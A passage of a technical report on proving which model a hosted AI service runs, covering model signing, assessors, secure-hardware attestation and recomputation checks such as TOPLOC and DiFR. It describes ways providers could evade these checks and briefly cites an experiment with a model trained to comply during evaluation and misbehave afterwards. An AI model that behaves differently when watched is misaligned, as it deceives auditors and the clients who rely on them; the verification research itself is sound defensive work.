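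The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the weights after training ends, and a developer who waits until publication would then sign the altered version. Google, which helped create the signing software, adds that the method assumes the training system itself is trustworthy.

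A signature can also cover claims about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's files, claims about how it was produced, and claims about other properties, such as a benchmark score. Each claim names the party attesting to it. A benchmark claim, for example, has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The recipient decides whether to believe that party, and can stop doing so if a claim turns out to be false. Signed claims could give certificates a common format and tie them to exact files, unlike a score listed next to a model's name. But the signature shows only who made the claim, and the Coalition notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

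All these checks require the files, which the client of a hosted service does not have. Google recommends verifying the signature when choosing a model for an application, including an online application. In a hosted service, the provider would carry out this check, and the client would have to trust the provider's report of the result.

Signing could still help with silent updates. Google recommends a system called Sigstore, which enters signatures in a public log. If a developer of closed models signed and logged every new version, clients could see when a new one appeared without seeing its weights, though they would not know which version had answered them.

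The services and marks compare as follows. None of them covers the answers that a client later receives.

| Service or mark | What the developer hands over | Whom to trust | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's evaluator (closed) | The finished model | Hugging Face | The model's score on a chosen dataset | Training data and method |
| Hugging Face's current "verified" badge | Access to the model for a test on Hugging Face's computers | Hugging Face | The score on a published benchmark | Training data and method |
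| AICert | The base model, training code and public data, all placed on a cloud machine | The cloud provider and AICert's software | Which inputs produced the weights | How the base model was trained, and whether the result is accurate or safe |
| Evaluation Cards' checkmark | Only the score | The developer | Whose account submitted the score | Whether the score is correct |
| Model signing | Nothing | The signer, and whoever vouches for its key | That the files are unchanged since signing | Whether the signer's claims about the model are true |

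### The audited model and the served model

Aguirre and Millet give an example in which an auditor correctly certifies that a model contains no protected intellectual property, but a dishonest provider then deploys a different one.

They therefore want auditors to be able to determine how a developer made a model, and users to be able to identify the model they are using and look up its test results. AICert addresses only the auditors' need, and only for fine-tuning.

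Even if a certificate includes a hash of the exact weights, the client has no direct evidence that the provider loaded them or that the answer came from them.

A certificate would have helped little when an intruder swapped the model at Prime Intellect. Any certificate for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would have remained valid during the 53 hours in which an altered copy was answering. A certified score on either of the two capability benchmarks that Prime Intellect later ran would even have been about right for the altered copy. A signature check when Prime Intellect first loaded the model would have passed, because the intruder replaced the weights afterwards. Repeated checks might have caught the change, but an attacker with administrative access, which OpenRouter said the intruder had, could perhaps have disabled them.

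A service can load the right weights and still perform worse than the certified model. Three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint but did far worse on a medical exam. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced how much the model reasons. If so, a certificate for the weights would have been correct, but its accuracy figure would have been far too high for the resellers' clients. A useful certificate therefore has to state the settings under which the certifier measured accuracy.

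Quantisation causes a related problem for honest hosts, because a quantised copy consists of different files and no longer matches the developer's signature. The Coalition for Secure AI asks whoever makes such a copy to sign it as a new model. The copy's accuracy may be almost the same as the original's, but somebody has to measure it again before a service can certify this.

Matching the served weights to the audited ones would also not protect clients from a model that behaves differently during tests. Aguirre and Millet point to an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to comply during evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour later. An auditor could certify such a model and the provider could serve the same weights, yet clients would not get the behaviour that the auditor saw. To rely on an audit, clients need to know which model is being served, but the audit also has to be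 good.

### Outside assessors inside the developers

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors to examine their work. Certifiers usually receive a copy of the model. When assessors come to the model instead, the weights can stay where they are, which avoids the main objection to giving certifiers a copy of a closed model.

Certification does not by itself show that the served model is the one that was audited. An assessor's report describes the systems the assessor saw during a certain period. The developer may update the model the following week, and a client who reads the report cannot connect it to a particular answer.

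Assessors inside a company could narrow the gap if they had access to the machines that serve clients. They could publish a hash of the weights they examined and, without warning, compare it with hashes of the weights on randomly chosen machines. As with a client's test requests, 29 random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding a substitute that ran on 10% of the machines. The assessors would have to compute the hashes with their own tools, because the company's software could report whatever hash they expected. They would also have to keep inspecting, since each inspection covers only the moment when it takes place.

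Clients would then be relying on the assessors' competence and independence, and on the company's account of which machines serve the public. The inspections would cover only the developer's own service, so a client who buys access through a reseller would still depend on the reseller to forward the request.

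## Attestation by secure hardware

An inspector who checks a provider's machines at random moments cannot see what they run between checks. With secure hardware, the machine that runs a model can sign a statement about the weights used for each answer. Duddu and colleagues proposed this in a 2024 poster, and researchers have since extended it to large language models.

### How a machine attests an answer

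A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect a single program or a whole virtual machine. Intel's SGX protects one program in a closed area of memory called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, which hold an entire operating system. Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has offered a matching confidential mode since its H100 generation.

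To attest an answer, the client and the provider's machine go through these steps:

1. The provider starts a TEE containing the serving software, and the processor hashes that software as it loads.
2. The software loads the model's weights into protected memory and hashes them.
3. The client sends a request together with a random number.
4. The software runs the model, then hashes the request and the answer.
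5. The hardware signs these hashes, the random number and its own hash of the software, using a key that never leaves the hardware.
6. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares each hash with the value it expects.

In their *Laminator* paper, Duddu and colleagues write the core of the signed statement as

Sign(h(M), h(I), h(O))

where h is the hash function, M the model, I the input and O the output. The client knows its own request and the answer it received, so it can compute h(I) and h(O) itself. If the model has open weights, the expected value of h(M) comes from the developer's published files. For a closed model, the client needs a value from the developer or from a certifier that has examined the weights.

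The signature proves only that a particular program reported these hashes. A dishonest program could hash one model and run another, so someone has to examine the program. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that if the source code is public and always builds into the same file, the client can independently compute the software's expected hash. If the software is secret, the client can confirm only that something with a certain hash is running. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret, but should publish the software that loads and runs them.

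### Old statements and borrowed statements

A signed statement does not expire by itself, so a provider could save one and reuse it later. The client's random number (a "nonce") prevents this, because an old statement cannot contain a number the client has just chosen.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attestation system for language models, warns that a provider could run the same request several times and return the answer it prefers. The paper suggests giving each nonce an expiry time, though a fast machine might still complete several runs before then. It also suggests attesting whole chat sessions, so that the statement covers the earlier questions and answers. A regulator may read a statement about training months later, when it is too late to choose a nonce, so the paper recommends a time stamp for such statements.

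A reseller could also obtain a genuine statement from one machine and send the client's requests to another. If every statement includes hashes of the request and the answer, the client will notice, because the hashes will not match what it sent and received. The same check exposes a relay that rewrites the client's instructions on the way.

Signing every answer takes time, so a service may prefer to attest once, when the client connects. It then has to tie the TEE's signed statement to that connection. The TEE can generate a key pair internally and include the public key in the statement. The client encrypts its requests with that key, and only the attested machine can decrypt them. *Attestable Audits*, a proposal for testing models inside TEEs, uses the same technique to let a developer send encrypted weights to a machine it does not control. The client has to check the statement with software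 it trusts, because if the reseller does the checking, the client still has to trust the reseller.

### Why a hash of the software is not enough

The processor's hash covers what is in protected memory when the TEE starts. Imamura notes that files opened later need a separate mechanism, such as a component of Linux that logs a hash of each file. Language models need such a mechanism because a serving program usually loads the model's weights from disk after it has started. If the program accepts any model that the provider puts in the right folder, the program's hash is the same whether it loads 70 billion weights or 8 billion. The client would then receive a valid signature that doesn't show which model answered.

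There are several ways to close this gap. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has the TEE hash the weights once at startup and refer to that hash in every later statement. The hash includes the "adapter", additional weights that modify the model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the TEE runs the weights only if their hash matches the one recorded during an earlier audit.

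The break-in at Prime Intellect changed only the weights, so a statement about the software alone would have remained valid for all 53 hours. If the statement had also included the weights, a client who checked it would have seen the wrong hash on the first request that reached the altered copy. This assumes that the software could not be made to swap weights after hashing them, which an examiner would have to check.

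A hash of the weights doesn't identify the settings, such as how much the model reasons. PAL\*M's statement about a chat covers the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the request, the answer and the conversation so far, but lists neither a system prompt nor sampling settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes the system prompt. The provider can also build settings into the attested software, so the software's hash covers them.

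Recording the settings would also help honest providers. If a statistical test wrongly indicates that a provider substituted a model, the provider can prove with its signed statement which authorised deployment it used.

### A chain from the answer to the training data

A client who knows a model's hash still needs to know whether the model is any good. Duddu and colleagues solve this by linking signed statements that contain the same hash. Take the hospital that wants to prove that half the patients in its training data were women, without showing anyone the records. It would run four operations in TEEs and publish the results (the hashes and the score here are invented, and real hashes are much longer):

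| Operation | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| Count the women in the training data | Dataset a41f is 50% women |
| Train the model | Dataset a41f and training settings 90c2 produced model 7c1e |
| Test the model | Model 7c1e scored 91% on test set e650 |
| Answer a client | Model 7c1e turned request 3b08 into answer d917 |

The client computes 3b08 and d917 from its own request and the answer. It then finds 7c1e in both the testing and training statements, and a41f in both the training and counting statements. It can conclude that its answer came from a model that scored 91% on a known test and was trained on a dataset in which half the people were women. If the hospital had tested one model and served another, or counted a different dataset from the one it trained on, the hashes would not match.

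The client also has to know what each program does. A badly written or malicious program could sign "91%" without testing anything. Laminator's checking software therefore lists which programs may sign which claims. In the prototype this list is part of the code, but the design allows an outside body to approve new programs.

Laminator accepts ordinary signed certificates from outside organisations for claims that no program can check, such as that the records describe real patients. The example also does not show whether the hospital trained its model on the test questions. Duddu and colleagues write that Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can compute, so another program could count the records that the training and test datasets share.

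A developer can also run many tests and publish only the good results. Imamura therefore advises clients to decide in advance which tests they require.

Chains can also link a quantised copy to the original model, even though quantising changes the hash. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the two hashes. An honest host could then serve the smaller copy and prove which model it came from.

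### The first prototypes

In their poster, Duddu and colleagues tested the idea by running a small network that sorts tiny colour pictures into ten classes in an SGX enclave. For 100 pictures, the network's computation took about 70 milliseconds and producing the attestation took about 7 milliseconds. Starting the enclave took 32 seconds, but this happens only once. Training took 514 seconds, and attesting it added about 5 milliseconds.

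These figures show that signing takes little time compared with the work it covers. The poster's tables do not include times for the same computation outside the enclave, so readers cannot tell from them how much the enclave itself slows the work.

The full Laminator system has four enclaves, one each for measuring datasets, training models, testing them and producing answers. Duddu and colleagues tried it on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, with models of up to 59 megabytes. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, 0.35% to the time for measuring accuracy and 2.05% to the time for measuring a dataset.

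For single predictions, however, attestation added between 40% and 3,955% to the running time. The largest increase was for a model that could load and classify a census record in under a millisecond, because the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign each result, however small the task.

Duddu and colleagues suggest a method with less overhead, in which the hardware attests once to a signing key created inside the enclave, and ordinary software then signs each answer with that key. Their results table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the timings in the same table give 17% to 117%, so the listed figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages.

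Most of the remaining delay was avoidable. With the largest model, hashing the input files, mainly the model itself, took 97 of the 102 extra milliseconds for each prediction. A server that keeps its model in protected memory needs to hash it only once.

### Attesting large language models

Laminator ran entirely on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for most language models. The same research group, with new co-authors, built PAL\*M for a TDX virtual machine connected to an Nvidia H100. PAL\*M's record includes the GPU's own signed statement about its firmware and settings. The virtual machine and the GPU also exchange keys at startup, so that the provider cannot attest one GPU and then use another.

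Training data posed a harder problem. A language model's training set can be too large for protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. Hashing the whole dataset beforehand is not enough, because the machine's owner could alter the disk afterwards. Hashing the records as they arrive would give a different result for each order.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, whose value does not depend on order. The software turns each record *dᵢ*, together with its position *i*, into a number. It then multiplies all the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

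H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Suppose three records give the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and *q* is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by *q*, regardless of the order in which the software reads the records. If somebody replaces the last record with one that gives 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, so finding a false dataset with the same result is infeasible. Including the position prevents the machine's owner from supplying one record when the software asks for another. The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once.

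The extra time depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
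| Calculating statistics of a book collection, data on disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that attestation has an overhead below 11% for common operations, but they don't count processing a single prompt as one. Their tables show overheads of up to 11.4% for the common operations. They calculate overhead as a share of the total time with attestation, which gives a smaller figure than dividing by the time without it. For a single prompt, they report an overhead of 66%, although attestation nearly tripled the time.

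The software spent 27 of the single prompt's 29 extra seconds hashing 15 gigabytes of weights. Over 50 prompts, the extra time averages about 0.6 seconds per prompt. If a server hashed its weights at startup and kept them in protected memory, a new session would need only about one second for attestation.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for possible attacks on a protocol. They gave the attacker control of the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machine. Using Tamarin, they confirmed that if a client accepts a statement, the TEE loaded the stated inputs and computed the stated output from them. The model assumes that the hardware keeps its keys secret and that nobody can break the hashes or signatures. It covers the exchange of messages but not the Python code that implements the protocol, so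 a programming error could still invalidate the result.

### Recording where a model came from

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies similar hardware to a model's development, in which one company might clean the data, another train the model and a third test it. Each step runs in a TEE, which signs hashes of all the step's inputs and outputs. The signed record goes into a log that its operator can add to but not secretly rewrite. Each entry also contains the hashes of the entries for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data.

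AICert keeps a comparable record of a single fine-tuning run. Atlas covers more of the process, and its TEEs can also keep the data secret. In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time.

Atlas records each change to a model but not each answer, so a client would still need another system to connect an answer to the log. In 2025 it did not fully support GPUs, and its users have to trust the log's operator. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes whole files, which leaves time for somebody to change a dataset between hashing and training.

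### The cost of confidential mode

PAL\*M's figures compare runs on a machine already in confidential mode, so they leave out the slowdown from the mode itself. Cai and colleagues measured that slowdown for Llama-3-8B on an H100. In confidential mode, the machine produced 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but only 3% fewer when handling 64 at once. The 3% figure matters more to a provider, which serves many clients at a time and charges by the token. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss, but the larger of its two models reached its maximum load sooner in confidential mode.

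Two studies measured how much performance Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs lose when running confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported a loss of 1% to 3% for well-configured services. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13% to 27%.

Much of the difference comes from the software. Both teams found that the GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode, and that the delays arise when the main processor and the GPU communicate. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of about 12 microseconds for each command. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. A step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode, so the machine produced a third fewer tokens per second.

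Software that bundles its commands avoids most of this delay. Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30% to 40% with standard software and under 1% on a single GPU after adjusting the software. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting and up to 92% with a small change to the code.

Some performance losses are harder to remove. GPUs that work together have to encrypt the data they exchange, which reduced training performance on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. Performance fell by about 14% for a large model that wrote short answers.

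In the earlier example, a model costs $6 per million tokens to run and sells for $10. A 3% loss of speed would raise the cost by about 19 cents, and a 30% loss would raise it by $2.57, more than half of the provider's $4 profit.

Both Blackwell studies come from companies in the confidential-computing business, Confidential.ai and Phala. Yin and Wang had the hardware for a limited time and ran each headline test only once. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. But the two teams agree on the cause, so a provider with well-tuned software can probably run most models with a small loss of performance.

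### Commercial hosts

Providers do not have to build such machines themselves. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both support GPUs with a confidential mode. Whether a service that uses these GPUs can prove which model answered depends on what its attestation covers.

Privacy is a major selling point of this hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* describes demand from organisations that send sensitive prompts and company data to a model. A service can keep this data private without proving which model it runs, because software can avoid leaking data whichever weights it loads. To check the model, the client should ask whether the signed statement includes a hash of the weights, where the expected hash is published, and whether the client's own software compares the two.

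The poster objected that certification requires developers to outsource training and inference. Attestation removes that requirement, since a developer with suitable hardware can run the model itself and still give clients proof. A developer that rents machines does rely on a host to run the model, but it can encrypt the weights so that only a TEE with the expected software can decrypt them. If the hardware works as intended, the host cannot copy the model.

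Attestation may also miss part of a large installation. When customers share a server with eight B300 GPUs, the host controls the switch that connects the GPUs. Yin and Wang report that a customer can verify its own virtual machine and the GPUs' confidential mode, but not the software that manages the switch or the routes that software sets up. The customer still has to trust the host for both.

### Trust in the chip makers

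A client who relies on PAL\*M has to trust both Intel and Nvidia instead of the provider. Either company could in principle certify a false key, and a design flaw in a popular chip would affect every provider that uses it.

Trusting the chip manufacturer instead of the provider is still an improvement for many clients. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model makes money from every answer, while Intel gains nothing from that fraud and would put its whole business at risk by helping. A client that uses many small providers also has to trust only a few large manufacturers. The argument is weaker for clients who fear a government that could pressure a manufacturer, or who want to check a provider that makes its own chips.

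### Attacks on the hardware

A more serious objection is that attackers can get around the hardware's protection. They can use side channels, inferring secrets from indirect signs such as timing, or physically tamper with the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from their threat model, as do Spoczynski and colleagues. In 2025, researchers published attacks on current server chips that undermined attestation itself.

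Theft of an attestation key is the worst outcome for checking which model answered. Whoever holds the key can sign a statement that any model produced any answer, and the client cannot tell it from a genuine one. Leaked model weights would harm the developer but would not make the signed statements false.

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable when the threat is an intruder who breaks in over the internet, as at Prime Intellect, but much less so when the suspect is the provider, which may own the machines and can therefore open them. A client can reduce this risk by choosing a provider that rents its machines from a large cloud company and so has no physical access to them. The client must then trust the cloud company not to help the provider.

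Manufacturers can also revoke a key once they know it has been stolen, and Imamura says a client's software should check lists of revoked certificates. Revocation does not help if the theft is undiscovered. Attestation therefore makes fraud harder and more expensive, but it cannot reliably stop a skilled and determined cheat when the provider physically controls the machine.

### Faults in the software

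Even perfect hardware would issue a valid attestation for faulty software. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy. An attestation can show that a developer ran a program meant to provide it, but not that the program provided it correctly.

Few clients could examine all the code in a serving system, which includes an operating system, drivers and machine-learning libraries. The rest will have to rely on experts, who need to examine the code again after each update.

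Imamura proposes a way to examine software that its owner wants to keep secret. One TEE runs tests on the source code and signs the results. Another builds the program from the same source code and signs the program's hash. A client can then confirm that the running program came from code that passed the tests, without seeing the code. The prototype automatically searched a Python script for security flaws. The client still depends on the quality of the tests, and a malicious build tool could insert a fault that the tests would miss.

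### Providers that do not attest

Unlike a statistical test, attestation works only if the provider takes part, and a provider that profits from substituting models has a strong incentive to refuse. Cai and colleagues regard the need for provider participation as the main barrier, since providers must have suitable hardware and be willing to offer attestation.

A provider could also attest some answers and not others. If the client's software accepts unsigned answers whenever the attested machine is busy, the provider can use its cheap substitute model then. The software has to reject unsigned answers, or at least mark them, even if this makes the service less reliable.

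## Recomputing part of the provider's work

A provider can also run the model on ordinary hardware, keep a small record of each computation and let somebody check a few of the records afterwards:

1. While the model writes an answer, the provider saves some of the numbers the model computes along the way, or a fingerprint of them, and hands over this evidence.
2. Later, a checker picks some of the answers at random.
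3. The checker runs the claimed model on the same text.
4. The checker compares the results with the provider's evidence.

The order of the first two steps matters because a provider that knew in advance which answers the checker would pick could run the genuine model for those alone. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider likewise has to commit to a record of the model's internal activity before the checker asks about it. The checker can pick from ordinary requests, so the provider has no special test requests to recognise.

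### Why checking is cheap, and who can do it

A language model writes one token at a time and spends much of that time moving its weights out of memory. A checker already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts this at three to five times the speed of writing. The provider's extra work is smaller than the checker's. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that recording the evidence took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights.

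The checker needs the model's weights, though, and the full text the model received, including any hidden system prompt. Some schemes also need the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the client of a closed model never has these. Even for an open-weight model, the client needs substantial GPU memory, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026). A client without it has to hire somebody who has it.

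For a closed model, the checker has to be the developer, a third party the developer trusts with the weights, or a TEE. Checks by the developer don't help a client who distrusts it, but they can help the developer find its own faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from appearing in answers. Regular reruns might have revealed it sooner.

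### Rounding errors leave room to cheat

A rerun may not reproduce the provider's numbers exactly because of rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. A checker who insisted on identical numbers would reject honest providers, so most schemes accept small differences.

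A dishonest provider can hide changes within that tolerance. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) measures this for files of quantised weights. If the checker has to allow for a range of computing environments, somebody can alter up to about 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights in a 4-bit file undetected.

The alternative is to make the computation repeatable. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests share the machine, so a rerun on the same hardware and software gives exactly the same result. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the loss of throughput at about 20%. In the earlier example of a model that costs $6 per million tokens to run, this would raise the cost to $7.50 and cut the provider's profit from $4 to $2.50. DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown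 from similar software for its V4 models, so better engineering may avoid most of the loss.

Repeatable software helps only if the checker can match the provider's set-up. Because hosts use different chips and programs, Karvonen and colleagues expect that checks will still need a tolerance.

### TOPLOC

Most of TOPLOC's creators work at Prime Intellect, the company whose DeepSeek endpoint an intruder later altered. Their method uses part of the "last hidden state", a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) that the model computes just before it chooses a token. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest entries and their positions. Rounding mostly disturbs small entries, so the large ones stay nearly the same on other hardware.

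To save space, the provider stores a formula that reproduces the entries. Suppose there were only two, a 4 at position 1 and a 10 at position 3. The formula 1 + 3x gives 4 when x is 1 and 10 when x is 3, so the provider only needs to store the coefficients 1 and 3. The checker reruns the model, finds the positions of its own largest entries and puts them into the formula. If another model wrote the record, the positions will usually be different and the formula will give values unrelated to the checker's entries. The real formula has 128 coefficients and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing the full hidden states for the same 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

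Computers store each of these numbers as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models, TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects a record if the mantissas of the numbers with matching exponents have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8.

Ong and colleagues tried this on three models with different GPUs and software:

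| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on other GPUs or with other software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

In these experiments, TOPLOC raised no false alarms and caught every substitution. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in the same experiments, so these results do not show how often the method would fail on new data.

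Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect too. They did not test weights altered to remove refusals, the change made at Prime Intellect. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation.

A provider can also defeat the method without altering the claimed model. It can have a cheap model write the answer, then run the claimed model once over the finished text and record the hidden states. The evidence will be correct because it shows only that the claimed model processed the text. If that run is done at three to five times the normal speed, it would cost $1.20 to $2 per million tokens in the earlier example. With $1 for the cheap model, the provider would pay $2.20 to $3 instead of $6.

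### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. To pick a token at random, common software adds random noise to the model's score for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the client sets the random seed, the checker can generate the same noise and work out which token the claimed model should have chosen. The provider doesn't have to store anything beyond the answer.

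For each token, the method, called Token-DiFR, computes

δ = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T × gₚ)

where ℓ is the model's score, g the noise and T the temperature. The subscript v marks the token the checker expected and p the one the provider returned. Suppose two candidates have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the noise is 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Their totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the checker expects the second. If the provider returned the first, δ is 0.3. Rounding errors should change the choice only when the totals are almost equal, so honest differences are usually tiny. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, and the checker averages δ over many tokens.

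Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models. The results below are for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measure how well the test separates altered from honest batches while raising false alarms on at most 1% of honest ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
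| Weights at 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results at 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The test was very good at finding a 4-bit copy but missed a small change in temperature. A simpler measure, how improbable the tokens were on average, caught the temperature change, but a provider can evade this check by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average looks right.

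A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states, as TOPLOC does. The provider compresses each hidden state into a few numbers with a random formula that the checker also knows. The checker does the same with its own hidden states and measures the distance between the two results. Four tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy perfectly. To detect the 8-bit intermediate results about equally well on different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. Activation-DiFR can't show which model wrote the text either.

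Deciding what counts as honest is difficult here too. Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B weights with Hugging Face's software and checked the answers against a reference run with the program vLLM. The average δ was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the 4-bit copy on vLLM. These averages exclude tokens that the checker's sampling rules would have ruled out, which were more common with the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest results. A client who accepted that software as legitimate would need a wider tolerance.

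A limited version of the test requires no changes from most providers. With randomness turned off, the seed no longer matters, so anyone with the weights can check an open-weight endpoint. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this for five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq came close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could evade the test by serving the genuine model only when the client turns randomness off.

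### Exact reruns from a record of the conditions

Cankaya takes a different approach to rounding errors, for inspectors who might have to check whether rival countries are keeping an agreement on AI. The errors usually aren't random, although they look it. With unmodified software, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when five things stayed the same: the type of GPU, the weights, the way the model was split between GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests handled together. The first four rarely change, and the provider can record the fifth as one whole number per step.

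The provider then only has to keep a hash of one hidden state, such as the one for the last token of a long answer. The checker recreates the conditions of the original run, recomputes the hash and compares the two. The hashes must match exactly, so a dishonest provider has no margin of error to exploit.

The checker does not need the same GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

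Exact reruns might also expose a provider that has a cheap model write the text, because processing a finished text rounds numbers differently from writing it token by token. Cankaya does not test this, and the list of conditions leaves out the random choice of tokens. The method also fails with software that adds numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them. This affected Kimi-K2-Thinking, the only model in Cankaya's main tests whose results varied between runs. The imitation program so far covers only Nvidia chips and model designs simpler than those of most leading models.

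### AFTUNE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses closed models with AFTUNE, a system in which a TEE at the provider checks both fine-tuning and answering. *VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) describes an earlier system that let a third party check outsourced training without seeing the data, but only for whether training had continued until the model stopped improving.

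A language model computes in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. AFTUNE divides the layers into blocks. The provider runs the full model on ordinary GPUs, saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes. The client later chooses a block to check. The TEE loads only that block, confirms that its weights and inputs match the hashes, recomputes the output and compares it with the saved one. Each block's output is the next one's input, so the hashes link the client's request to the answer. The weights stay secret, and the TEE doesn't need enough memory to hold the whole model. In the experiments, it had 16 gigabytes.

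With four layers per block, Jin and colleagues measured these costs:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 21% | 17% |
| Data saved during this fine-tuning | 146 GB | 206 GB |
| Time to check one fine-tuning block | 48 s | 78 s |
| Extra time for one request | 4% | 7% |
| Data saved per request | 0.84 MB | 0.88 MB |
| Time to check one block of a request | 12.5 s | 27 s |

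The reported overhead of serving requests is probably lower than a secure service would need. Jin and colleagues found that at 16 bits, the usual precision, rounding errors are so large that a provider could alter the numbers passed between blocks enough to change an answer and stay within the tolerance. They recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers, which doubles the memory the weights need. They used 16 bits by default, and the reported overhead does not appear to include the increase from switching to 32.

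Under such an arrangement, a client can demand:

- a published hash of the base model, fixed before the contract starts
- hashes for every stage of the fine-tuning and for every request
- a check of any block, chosen after the provider has sent the hashes
- a check of every block, if the client wants certainty and accepts the delay

If the provider swaps the whole model for one answer, checking any single block of that answer reveals it. Fine-tuning gives a provider more ways to cheat, and the client can choose which blocks to check based on the kind of cheating it suspects. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks at random has an 87.3% chance of catching a provider that skips a quarter of the training. If the provider instead tampers with 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of blocks at random has only a 35.9% chance of catching it. Checking half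 as many blocks, all chosen from those that receive training data, raises the chance to 97.8%, apparently because this covers about 13 of the 16 such blocks.

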